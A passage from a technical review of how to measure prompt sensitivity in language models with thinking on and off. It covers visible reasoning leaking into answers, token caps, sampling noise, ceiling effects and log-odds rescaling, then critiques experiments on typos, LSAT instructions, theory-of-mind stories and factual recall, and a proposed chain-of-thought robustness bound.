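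The sixth model, Gemini-3-Flash, could only have its thinking reduced to a minimum. Only four models were tested in the prefix mode. A judge model then decided whether the visible text before the answer contained a step of inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Its decisions matched those of five human annotators 98.8% of the time on a sample of 600 outputs.

With thinking off, visible reasoning appeared in 5% of responses to yes-or-no questions, 46% of responses to multiple-choice questions and 99.7% of responses to open-ended mathematics problems. The strict instruction reduced these figures to 0.1%, 5% and 62%. It also lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems by about 15 points, averaged over the five models that could switch thinking off completely. The prefix mode, which comes closest to a true single-shot test, lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems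 from 84% to 33%, counting only the first answer. On yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 84% to 75%.

The form of the question explains part of this pattern. Lei and colleagues wrote the same numerical questions in three forms and gave them to Qwen3-32B with thinking off. The model still wrote out visible reasoning in 87% of responses when the question was multiple choice, 37% when it had to accept or reject a proposed answer, and 90% when it had to produce the number.

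*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the same leakage in three smaller Qwen3 models. On two mathematics benchmarks and GPQA Diamond, a judge model detected reasoning in 92 to 100% of the responses written with thinking off.

Comparing scores with thinking on and off therefore means different things on different benchmarks. On yes-or-no questions, it is close to comparing reasoning with no reasoning. On open-ended mathematics, it compares long reasoning with shorter reasoning, so equal prompt sensitivity in both modes wouldn't show that reasoning has no effect.

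The wording can also change how much a model reasons when thinking is off. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Qwen3-235B gave a bare answer 98% of the time with thinking off but only 14% of the time when the prompt also told it to think step by step. A set of paraphrases could contain weaker cues that researchers don't notice. One template in *Flaw or Artifact?* begins "Take a thoughtful pause". With thinking off, such a phrase might prompt a few lines of reasoning that the other templates don't, while with thinking on the model would write a trace anyway. The model would then look more sensitive to wording with thinking off, because only some of the templates would have prompted it to reason.

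*HRBench* (2026), a benchmark for models whose thinking can be switched on or off, counts thinking tokens to check whether the switch worked. More than 100 tokens counts as thinking, and fewer than 10 counts as not thinking. This check detects a failed switch but misses reasoning that appears in the visible answer instead, so an evaluator should also count the answer's tokens and read a sample of responses.

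### Instructions about how to reason

An evaluator might try to make the modes more alike by telling the model how to reason, for example in fewer than 80 words. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning models obey such instructions. It paired each of 300 mathematics and science questions with one of six instructions: reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, use JSON (a structured data format), write only in capitals, or use no commas. A program or a language-identification tool checked whether the model had complied.

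Across six open models, only 15.6% of reasoning traces followed instructions on how to write them. When the instructions applied to reasoning in the main answer, 57.3% of answers followed them. Compliance varied greatly by type of instruction. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but no model wrote any traces in JSON or in capitals. Some of the gap between traces and answers may be due to length, since a single comma in a long trace counts as a failure when the instruction forbids commas. Models also complied less often on harder sets of questions, even after Kwon and colleagues controlled for the length of the reasoning.

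Further training on 238 examples of compliant reasoning helped a little. GPT-OSS-20B then followed the instruction in 27% of traces, up from 11%, but its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%.

An evaluator therefore can't rely on instructions to keep traces the same length or style across wordings. The results also affect which prompt variants are comparable. A variant that requests JSON can change everything a single-shot model writes, but a reasoning model may solve the problem in ordinary prose before formatting the answer. If the reasoning model's score barely changes, the instruction may not have affected the part of the output where the model solved the problem.

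### Token limits and sampling settings

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model may write. A cap that is more than enough for a direct answer can cut off a reasoning trace before the model reaches an answer, and most scoring programs count a missing answer as wrong.

Token limits may have cut off some reasoning traces in *Thinking Inertia*. Lei and colleagues gave the two smaller Qwen3 models 4,096 tokens with thinking on and 1,024 with it off. On MATH, Qwen3-4B scored 55% with thinking on and 69% with it off, and Qwen3-32B scored 59% with it on and 72% with it off. Using 500 problems from the same benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 4,750 tokens with thinking on, which is more than the 4,096 allowed in *Thinking Inertia*. Thinking helped in their tests, where Qwen3-8B scored 93% with it on and 83% with it off. Cut-off traces are the most likely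 reason that scores were lower with thinking on in *Thinking Inertia*, though other differences between the two studies could have contributed.

A cap on trace length can also create prompt sensitivity. Suppose a model solves 90% of the items it finishes under either of two wordings, but the cap cuts off 5% of traces under one wording and 20% under the other. The scores are then 85.5% and 72%, and the difference comes entirely from trace length. With a much lower cap, the model would almost never finish under either wording, so both scores would be near zero and the model would look stable.

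Dropping the unfinished runs would skew the scores, because long traces are more common on hard items and the remaining items would be easier on average. It is better to raise the token limit until few traces reach it and to report the share of unfinished runs for each variant. Kwon and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens, which may still be too few for some competition problems, since Qwen3-8B averaged more than 11,000 on AIME'24 with thinking on.

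Sampling settings are harder to equalize. Some providers don't let users choose the temperature of their reasoning models, and Lei and colleagues set it to zero only "wherever the endpoint supports it". *Flaw or Artifact?* decodes without sampling, while *ReasonIF* uses a temperature of 1. A reasoning model that samples its trace usually has a higher noise floor than a single-shot model at temperature zero, so comparing their flip rates directly overstates the reasoning model's prompt sensitivity.

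Using the same temperature in both modes wouldn't make the noise equal, because a direct answer may require sampling only a few tokens, while a reasoning trace requires sampling thousands. The evaluator has to measure the noise floor separately in each mode and subtract it.

### Unequal compute per answer

Reasoning also uses more computation. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B wrote about five times as many tokens with thinking on as with it off, on both the 500 MATH problems and GPQA Diamond. With the same number of tokens, an evaluator could have run the model about five times with thinking off and taken a majority vote.

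Voting alone can change measured prompt sensitivity. If a model solves an item with probability p, and five independent runs vote on whether the answer is the right one, the vote is correct with probability

$$M(p) = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

If a model solves an item 90% of the time under one wording and 80% under another, voting raises those rates to 99% and 94%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. But if the rates start at 70% and 60%, voting raises them to 84% and 68%, and the gap grows to about 15 points. Extra computation can therefore make a model look more or less sensitive, depending on how hard the items are.

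Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Someone choosing between two modes of a product can compare the scores as they are and consider cost separately. A researcher who wants to know whether reasoning itself changes sensitivity needs a third condition, in which the model answers several times without reasoning, a vote selects the final answer, and the total number of tokens is about the same as in the reasoning mode.

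### Accuracy near the ceiling

A model that is nearly always right has little room to vary, because the variance due to wording can't exceed the total variance, p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. This limit is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 at 98% accuracy and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 at 60%, about 12 times as large. If wording accounts for 5% of the variance in both cases, the standard deviation of an item's chance of success across wordings is typically 3 percentage points for the more accurate model and 11 for the other. The more accurate model looks much more stable, even though wording accounts for the same share of its variance.

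The average score also limits the spread between variants. If ten variants average 98%, none can score below 80%, even if the other nine score 100%. If they average 60%, one could score zero and another 100%. A test on which a frontier model has reached the maximum score, such as the one in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leaves almost no room to detect sensitivity in that model.

Measures that ignore correctness can also reach a ceiling. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tests whether models from five families give the same verdict when a moral scenario is paraphrased. Every model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of the ten pairs of scenarios, both with and without thinking. Two models dropped from ten to nine with thinking on, but a change of one pair is within the margin of error of about 20 points.

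One remedy is to measure changes in log-odds. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose a rewording halves a model's odds of answering correctly. A model that scores 98% has odds of 49 to 1, and halving them lowers its score to 96.1%, a loss of 1.9 points. A model that scores 60% has odds of 1.5 to 1 and falls to 42.9%, a loss of 17.1 points. In both cases, the log-odds fall by 0.69.

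The choice of scale can change which model looks more sensitive. The table below uses the ARC-Challenge results from *Flaw or Artifact?* with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Dividing each standard deviation by p(1 − p) converts it approximately to log-odds.

| Model | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across templates, in points | Standard deviation in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 0.94 | 0.07 |
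| Ministral-8B | 83.5% | 1.05 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2-7B | 85.9% | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.3% | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.7% | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.9% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.2% | 0.37 | 0.10 |

GPT-4.1-mini is the most stable model and Ministral-8B the least when sensitivity is measured in points. In log-odds, GPT-4.1-mini is the second most sensitive, behind Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each figure is based on only 12 scores, so both rankings are uncertain.

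Flips can be put on the same scale. Let p_i and p_i′ be the chances of solving item i under two wordings. With one run of each, the chance that only the first is right, divided by the chance that only the second is right, is

$$\frac{p_i(1-p_i')}{(1-p_i)\,p_i'} = \frac{p_i/(1-p_i)}{p_i'/(1-p_i')}$$

The right-hand side is the ratio of the two odds. If the rewording multiplies the odds by the same factor on every item, easy or hard, an evaluator can estimate the fall in log-odds as ln(b/c), where b is the number of items that go from right to wrong and c is the number that go from wrong to right. If b is 40 and c is 20, the estimate is 0.69, so the new wording halves the odds.

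The standard error of this estimate is about √(1/b + 1/c), which is 0.27 in the example. A model near the ceiling might have only four losses and two gains. The estimate would again be 0.69, but its standard error would be 0.87. The log-odds scale therefore removes the bias but doesn't make up for the shortage of data. The method also can't detect a rewording that helps on some items and hurts on about as many others, because b and c would then be about the same.

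Matching items by difficulty is the main alternative. The evaluator runs a pilot in both modes and keeps the items that each mode solves, say, 40 to 80% of the time. The evaluator then needs fresh runs for the measurement, because some items will have landed in that range by luck. Few items may qualify, since reasoning often turns a hard item into an easy one, and those that remain may be unusual. Choosing different items for each mode gives more data, but then the modes are tested on different questions, some of which may be easier to reword without harm.

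### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) compares 25 configurations of models that read both images and text, with thinking on and off. It changes only the reasoning control, keeping the same 2,415 prompts and the other available sampling settings in both modes. One judge model marks correctness throughout.

To measure prompt sensitivity, the evaluator would add several variants of every prompt and run each variant repeatedly in both modes. The variants should be the same in each mode and contain no cues about how much to think. The judge should see only the final answer, so it can't tell which mode produced it. The token cap should be high enough that almost every run finishes. The evaluator should then subtract each mode's noise floor from its wording effect and compare the modes on what remains, in points and in log-odds, and on the number of tokens used.

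Even this design can't remove the effects of training, because a model trained to reason differs from one that never learned to, even with its thinking off. Wang and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one on reasoning traces, one on direct answers and one on a mixture. On the 500 MATH problems, the version trained only on direct answers scored 53% and wrote an average of 430 tokens, while the mixed version with thinking off scored 77% and averaged 2,971. An evaluator can test the mixed version in both modes to find out whether turning thinking on makes a product less sensitive to wording. Comparing the two versions trained on only one kind of response is a better way to find out how training on reasoning affects sensitivity.

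## What experiments find about reasoning and prompt sensitivity

Four experiments from 2026 each include only part of the design needed for a fair comparison. They provide fairly good evidence that strong reasoning models keep almost the same average score when the instructions around a question change. It is much less clear whether reasoning causes this stability, because the one large comparison of a single model with and without a chain of thought found nearly the same sensitivity in both conditions.

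### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, and altered the prompts in four ways. Word-level changes added typos or spaces, deleted small words such as "of" and "to", or split and merged words. Padding placed five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Augmentation added a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase. Paraphrasing replaced the question with a GPT-4o rewording.

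Each model answered every altered prompt once. For five of the models, the table shows how many points average accuracy fell under the most harmful change in each group.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
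| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes hurt every model by a similar amount, but the changes were severe. The default setting gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, probably far more typos than most users make. Even so, a judge model checked 2,400 examples of the four riskiest word-level changes and found only five that had lost information needed for the answer.

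Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5, and the estimated effect on GPT-5 is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points because the effect differed greatly between benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase by another language model may even make a question easier by putting it in more standard language. If so, these paraphrases are a milder test than rewording by people would be.

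The GPT-5 results also provide little evidence about reasoning. With minimal thinking, GPT-5 scored lower than Qwen3-32B, a much cheaper open model, so its large losses came when it was hardly reasoning and don't show how it would respond to the same typos after a long reasoning trace.

When the variance was split between items and prompts, prompts accounted for roughly half in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds, and they depend on how harsh the prompt changes are, since heavier typos would raise the prompt share of every model. The shares can therefore be used to rank models tested with the same changes, but a model's share could differ under other changes.

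The evidence for the drops in average accuracy is stronger. Over thousands of questions, the gains and losses from run-to-run variation nearly cancel, so noise is unlikely to explain a drop of six or nine points. The changes also affected some models more than others, which matters for leaderboards because a single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

Results on two open-ended benchmarks are harder to interpret. On HumanEval, the set of programming problems, word-level changes lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied damaged words into its code, such as "numbe r" where the program needed "number", so the code wouldn't run even though the logic was often right. A space inside a variable name changes a program, so it is doubtful whether these prompts still set the same task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, padding lowered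 Qwen3-32B's score from 65% to 20% but Llama-3.3-70B's only from 54% to 49%. Both original scores are low for such easy problems, which suggests the scoring program missed some right answers.

### One model with and without a chain of thought

The most direct evidence on reasoning comes from a further test by Romanou and colleagues. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 with and without a chain-of-thought prompt, on the original questions and on versions with typos, deleted words or extra spaces. The table adds two rescaled measures to their results.

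| | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original prompts | 92.00% | 93.02% |
| Accuracy on altered prompts | 89.21% | 90.64% |
| Fall in accuracy | 2.79 points | 2.38 points |
| Rise in the number of errors | 35% | 34% |
| Fall in log-odds | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The altered prompts lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without the chain of thought and by 2.38 points with it, so the chain of thought reduced the loss by 15%. (The paper gives 17% because it divides the difference by 2.38 instead of 2.79.) The difference is probably not due to chance, since a regression found it statistically significant (p ≈ 0.005). But the regression measures accuracy in points, and the model with the chain of thought started closer to 100%. Measured in log-odds, the two losses are almost identical. The altered prompts raised the number of errors by about a third in both conditions,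 and the model with the chain of thought mainly made fewer errors to begin with.

This is good evidence that a prompted chain of thought did little to protect Claude Opus 4.5 from damaged words. The result may not hold for longer traces, because the experiment told the model to reason in the prompt instead of using its separate thinking mode. The experiment also did not test padding, augmentation or paraphrases.

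This comparison may understate the effect because Romanou and colleagues dropped a question from both conditions if their program couldn't extract an answer. If typos make a model more likely to answer in the wrong format, this rule leaves out some of the damage. In their main results, the same three changes lowered Claude's score by an average of 5.1 points, nearly twice the loss found here. Part of that difference probably comes from weighting, since the main results count all six benchmarks equally and this comparison pools all the questions.

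The standard multiple-choice prompt told models to analyse the question first and allowed any amount of reasoning before the final letter, so the main results don't cleanly test answering without reasoning either.

Romanou and colleagues also tested whether altering the prompts damaged the reasoning itself. GPT-5 rated each chain of thought from 0 to 100 for coherence, completeness and clarity. Altered prompts lowered the average rating by about two points, from 89, and higher-rated chains more often led to right answers. They conclude that reasoning helps mainly when the altered prompt leaves the reasoning intact. But the link between ratings and accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rating prompt included the correct answer. GPT-5 could have marked a chain down because it led to the wrong option.

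### Different instructions for the same question

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* describes an experiment that varied the instructions around the questions but kept the questions the same. It tested eight models trained to reason on 1,037 questions from ten past versions of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Two of them are small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they learned to imitate its reasoning traces.

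A minimal prompt asked for the answer. A structured prompt told the model that it was an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and set out a five-step method. A constrained prompt required the model to reply with only one letter.

| Model | Minimal | Structured | Letter only | Same answer in five repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 91.7% |
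| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 94.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 92.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 88.9% |
| R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% | 35.3% |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% | 44.6% |

No model's overall score differed significantly between prompts. A non-significant result can simply mean that a study is too small, so the experiment also tested for equivalence, which requires the data to rule out a true difference of more than 2 points in either direction. On the full set of questions, all three pairs of prompts passed for the first five models in the table. Two pairs passed for QwQ-32B and none for the distilled models. (The paper also counts passes on each section of the test, but its totals conflict. Gemini 2.5 Pro passes eight of nine comparisons in the main results and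 five of nine in the appendix.)

It would be easy to read the distilled models' failure as a sign of prompt sensitivity, but they had almost no chance of passing. When the experiment reordered the answer options, the 7B model went from right to wrong on 150 questions and from wrong to right on 158. If two prompts produced a similar number of changes, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be

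$$\frac{\sqrt{150 + 158}}{1037} \approx 1.7 \text{ points}$$

To pass, the observed difference would have to be at least 2.8 points (1.645 standard errors) inside the 2-point limit. Even two identical scores would fail, because a difference of zero is only 2 points inside it. This model could not have passed with fewer than about 2,000 questions.

The distilled models' averages changed by no more than 1.5 points, which is within the expected noise. Their accuracy was 57 to 63%, so a ceiling effect can't explain this stability. They may be better evidence than GPT-5 that these three instructions make little difference to the average score of a model trained to write traces.

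Their individual answers were far less stable, but much of that instability comes from sampling. The 7B model gave the same answer in all five repeated runs on only 35.3% of the questions. When five answers are not unanimous, at least four of the ten pairs disagree, so the model's noise floor is at least 0.4 × 64.7%, or 26%. Reordering the options changed whether it was right on 30% of the questions, with nearly equal losses and gains. Sampling could account for most of those changes. The paper doesn't give the corresponding counts for the three prompts, so it's unclear whether instructions changed which questions a model got right.

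A limit of 2 points is loose for the strongest models. Gemini 2.5 Pro made errors on 1.4% of questions with the minimal prompt, so a 2-point rise would more than double its error rate. Prompts may have had effects like this on the logical reasoning questions, where Gemini's error rate rose from 0.9% with the minimal prompt to 2.5% with the structured one, and Kimi K2 Thinking's rose from 2.2% to 4.1%. The p-values for differences between the three prompts were 0.009 and 0.046, respectively. With eight models and two sections, chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.05, so these results only weakly suggest that an elaborate method can interfere with a model that already has its own.

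Results from a small sample can be misleading. On 77 questions from a test released after the models' training cutoff, the distilled Llama model scored 53.2% with the minimal prompt and 70.1% with the letter-only prompt, a statistically significant difference. On the larger set of 1,037 questions, it scored 63.2% and 62.7% with the same two prompts.

The 77 newer questions also help check for memorisation. The larger set is old enough to be in the models' training data, and a model that had memorised an answer would give it under almost any instructions. The strong models scored about as well on the new questions as on the old ones, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of their stability.

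The experiment also tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 with thinking off, the only two of the eight models that allowed it. GPT-5's score fell from 98.8% to 95.5% and Claude's from 97.9% to 95.4%. The scores with thinking on match those for the minimal prompt, so this test seems to have used only that prompt. The paper reports no results for the other two prompts with thinking off, so although it shows that reasoning models are stable under these instructions, it doesn't show that reasoning causes the stability.

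Adding the missing conditions would help, but the three prompts are poorly suited to them. With thinking off, the structured prompt would probably produce visible reasoning, while the letter-only prompt would prevent it. A large gap between the two could then come entirely from the amount of reasoning. A cleaner test would use several versions of the minimal prompt, such as "What is the answer?" and "Which option is correct?"

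### Stories with changed facts

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, did compare thinking on and off across altered prompts. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. A standard test tells a story in which someone leaves an object in one place and another person moves it while the first is away. The first person should look where they left it, because they don't know that it has moved.

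Earlier work had shown that small changes to such stories made GPT-3 fail. De Haan and colleagues wrote 14 new questions on the same principles and gave them to four reasoning models and to Claude with thinking off. Each question earned 0, 0.5 or 1 point. The scores add up to 10 points for Claude with thinking on, 7 for Claude with it off, and 9 to 9.5 for the other reasoning models. Claude scored higher with thinking on than with it off on six questions, and lower on none.

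The consistent pattern is encouraging, but the sample is very small. The questions come in pairs that share an alteration, and the six gains come from only four pairs. If thinking made no difference, all four pairs would still show gains about one time in 16.

De Haan and colleagues also scored the two versions of Claude differently. With thinking off, they asked it to explain its answer and gave half credit if it then changed that answer. With thinking on, they graded its reasoning summary without asking a follow-up question. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude without thinking first answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes, then corrected itself when asked why, and received half a point. The follow-up question raised its score there, but could also have lowered its score by half a point if it had led Claude to retract a right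 answer. Every gain from thinking was half a point, so this difference in procedure could have substantially affected the result.

A more basic reason not to count these results as evidence about prompt sensitivity is that the alterations change the facts of the story and sometimes the right answer. In one question, the moved object is a flower that now lies in plain view on a suitcase, so its owner should see it when he returns to the room. Claude with thinking on called this a "classic false belief task" in its summary and answered that he would look in the old place. Every model failed both questions of this type. A model that ignored the wording would also fail them, because the right answer changes. The study tests whether thinking helps a model notice an important detail in a familiar story, and it provides weak evidence that thinking does help.

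On more conventional tests, thinking made little difference. Claude did equally well overall with thinking on or off when tested on stories about lies, jokes and sarcasm. On a test of complicated social situations, it answered 100% of questions correctly with thinking on and 92% with it off.

De Haan and colleagues also collected published results from a benchmark that rewords the standard stories. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 64% at both low and high reasoning effort, but its accuracy on each type of story changed. At low effort, it answered 62.5% of questions correctly when a character had a false belief and 65.5% when the character knew the truth. At high effort, the figures were 99.5% and 28.5%. More reasoning seems to have made the model treat most stories as false-belief tests. A study that checked only whether answers matched across reworded false-belief stories would have rated the high-effort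 model very stable and missed its lower accuracy when the character knew the truth.

### Different phrasings of a question about a fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) has the best data for separating the effects of phrasing from those of sampling. The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected eight responses to each question at a temperature of 1, both with and without thinking. Each fact has four open questions, two for each part of the fact. For example, two ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. In each pair, one question is worded closely to Wikipedia and the other uses more natural language.

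In this study, a model "knows" a fact if it answers all four questions correctly in more than half of its responses. The study also tested whether the model could complete the original Wikipedia passage, as a sign that it had stored the fact. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they couldn't recall 25 to 33%. Thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall without it.

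This may not show that thinking makes knowledge less dependent on phrasing, even though a model must succeed with every phrasing to pass, because the four questions also differ in direction. Asking for the band instead of the venue changes the right answer, so by the usual definition it makes a new item. Models did worse on these reversed questions, and thinking helped especially with them. If a model failed both phrasings of the reversed question without thinking and passed both with it, the fact could become "known" without any change in the model's sensitivity to phrasing.

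The pass mark can also make thinking appear to reduce sensitivity to phrasing when it only raises accuracy. Suppose a model answers each of the four questions correctly 60% of the time, so phrasing makes no difference. The chance that at least five of eight responses are right is 59% for one question and 0.59⁴, or about 12%, for all four. If thinking raises the model's accuracy to 90% on every question, the chance of passing all four rises to 98%. The fact would usually move from "not known" to "known with thinking", although phrasing made no difference before or after.

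The same responses would allow a more direct test. For each fact and direction, one could compare the success rates of the two phrasings, subtract the variance expected from sampling eight responses, and check whether the remainder is smaller with thinking on. Because one phrasing follows Wikipedia closely, the comparison would also show whether thinking helps more when a question departs from text the model probably saw in training.

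The experiment also covers two kinds of reasoning. The Gemini and newer GPT models used their built-in thinking, while GPT-4.1 and the Gemma 3 models were prompted to reason step by step. The two kinds should be compared separately, because adding an instruction to reason changes the prompt as well as the amount of reasoning.

### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to disagree partly because they changed different things.

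| Experiment | What changed in the prompt | Reasoning on and off | Responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | Spelling, spacing and small words | Prompted, with all the changes | 1 |
| *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* | Instructions around the question | Built-in, apparently with one prompt only | 1, and 5 in a separate test |
| de Haan and colleagues | Facts in the story | Built-in, with all the changes | Apparently 1 |
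| Calderon and colleagues | Phrasing and direction of the question | Both kinds, with all the changes | 8 |

A model can often answer without following instructions on method, as long as it has the question. The LSAT prompts left every question complete, so a model trained to reason could ignore the suggested method and use its own. Kwon and colleagues found that most traces don't follow instructions on how to write them, which fits this explanation. Typos and missing words damage the question itself, so the model must first work out what was asked. If it gets that wrong, a long trace will go wrong as easily as a short one. This may be why a chain of thought gave Claude Opus 4.5 so little protection, although the experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

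Accuracy explains another part of the disagreement, since reasoning usually brings a model closer to the maximum score, where there is less room for scores to vary. For this reason, Claude's smaller loss with a chain of thought almost disappears when measured in log-odds. Accuracy isn't the only factor, though, because the distilled LSAT models' averages were stable even though they were only around 60%. The models in all four experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models probably score higher on the same benchmarks, so repeating the tests would require harder questions.

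Trained and prompted reasoning may also behave differently, and they were tested separately. The large comparison on typos used prompted reasoning, so Claude Opus 4.5's result is weak evidence of how it would perform with its built-in thinking. The LSAT study used models trained to reason, but it didn't vary the instructions with thinking off. We also can't infer from GPT-5's stability on the LSAT how well it would handle questions with typos.

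All four experiments use questions with an answer key, and reasoning could have a quite different effect on questions without one. For example, a model might answer a question correctly 60% of the time under one wording and 70% under another. If reasoning raises these rates to 90% and 95%, the gap narrows from 10 percentage points to 5, because the model already favoured the right answer under both wordings.

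Suppose a user asks for a laptop recommendation. The model suggests brand A 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another, and otherwise suggests brand B. If reasoning strengthens whichever preference the model already had, the rates might become 90% and 10%. The effect of the wording, measured as flips in excess of the noise floor, would then rise from 4% to 64%. The model would also become more consistent on each wording, so someone who only repeated the same prompt would conclude that reasoning had made it more reliable.

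These numbers are invented, and reasoning could also make the model consider both brands more evenly. The example shows why results from mathematics or law questions don't apply to advice, recommendations or moral judgments.

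## How a change of wording travels through a chain of thought

A reasoning trace can reduce or amplify the effect of a change in wording. The effect shrinks if the model restates two differently worded questions in the same way, or if it notices a misreading and corrects it. The effect grows if the new wording alters an early token that commits the model to a different method. Both can happen in the same model, which may be one reason the experiments above found stable scores under some changes and clear losses under others.

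### Restating the problem and checking the answer

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gives the best description of how damping could work. It examines DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model with openly readable traces, and finds that these traces follow a consistent order. R1 first defines the problem by restating what it has to find. It then breaks the problem into parts and works towards a first answer. Next, it goes through one or more cycles of reconstruction, in which it rechecks the answer or tries another approach, before settling on a final answer.

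The problem-definition stage could remove many differences in wording. If the traces for all three versions of the 3.5-hour question begin with "I need to convert 3.5 hours to minutes", the later steps in each trace follow the same sentence. The original prompt remains part of the model's input, so its wording could still have some effect. A restatement can also introduce a mistake, such as turning 3.5 hours into 3 hours and 50 minutes, and the later steps will then start from that mistake.

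Whether the mistake survives depends on the later checks. Let q be the chance that a wording leads to a misreading, and c the chance that the model later catches it. If nothing else goes wrong,

$$\text{error rate} = q(1 - c)$$

In the earlier example, the model misread one wording in 10% of runs and another in 30%. If it catches 80% of misreadings under both, the error rates fall to 2% and 6%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 4, but the second wording still causes three times as many errors. Checking that works equally well under every wording therefore makes scores more stable without changing the ratio of errors. Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar pattern with typos, which raised its errors by about a third both with and without a chain of thought. To reduce the ratio, checks would have to work better on the wordings that cause more misreadings.

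R1's checks may not be independent enough to catch a misreading. Marjanović and colleagues found that it often returned to formulations of the problem it had already examined, which they call rumination. A check that starts from the same misreading will probably confirm it. They also found that each problem has a best range of trace lengths, and that accuracy was substantially lower for traces above that range.

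Rewording a question doesn't always lead to the same answer. On moral and cultural questions, R1 reasoned for longer in English than in Chinese, and its answers reflected different values in the two languages. This only suggests that ordinary rewording could change answers too, because translation is an extreme kind of rewording and a moral question may carry different assumptions in another language.

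*Thoughtology* describes stages that could reduce the effect of a change in wording, but it doesn't measure by how much. Other models may not go through the same stages. In a smaller follow-up, Qwen3 reasoned much like R1, but OpenAI's gpt-oss followed a very different pattern.

### A bound on the effect of rewording

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, tried to prove that longer reasoning damps changes to the prompt. They represent the prompt as a vector x (a list of numbers) and the reworded prompt as x + δ, so the length of δ, written ‖δ‖, measures how large the change is. The state of the reasoning after step k is another vector, h_k. Each step computes a new state from the previous one and the prompt:

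$$h_k = f(h_{k-1}, x), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

The difference that the rewording has made to the state after step k is ε_k. The proof assumes that f is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs:

$$\|f(h, x) - f(h', x')\| \le \gamma\|h - h'\| + C\|x - x'\|$$

Here γ limits how much of an existing difference in the state can survive a step, and C limits how much new difference the prompt can add at each step. The prompt matters at every step because the model keeps reading it. The theorem then gives a limit on the difference after the last step, K:

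$$\|\varepsilon_K\| \le \left(A\gamma^K + \frac{C}{1-\gamma}(1-\gamma^K)\right)\|\delta\|$$

A is the largest possible value of ‖ε₁‖/‖δ‖, the difference after the first step relative to the change in the prompt. The paper assumes that γ is below 1, so each step shrinks the difference left by the previous one. As K grows, γ^K goes to zero and the upper bound approaches C/(1 − γ) times ‖δ‖. At that level, each step removes as much difference as the prompt adds.

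Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bound falls as the number of steps increases, so longer reasoning reduces the effect of rewording, but that no amount of reasoning can remove the effect entirely.

### Does the bound fall with more steps?

The first conclusion needs a condition that the paper doesn't state. Rearranging the expression in brackets gives

$$\frac{C}{1-\gamma} + \left(A - \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\right)\gamma^K$$

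Only γ^K depends on the number of steps, and it shrinks as K grows. The bound therefore falls if A is greater than C/(1 − γ) and rises if A is smaller.

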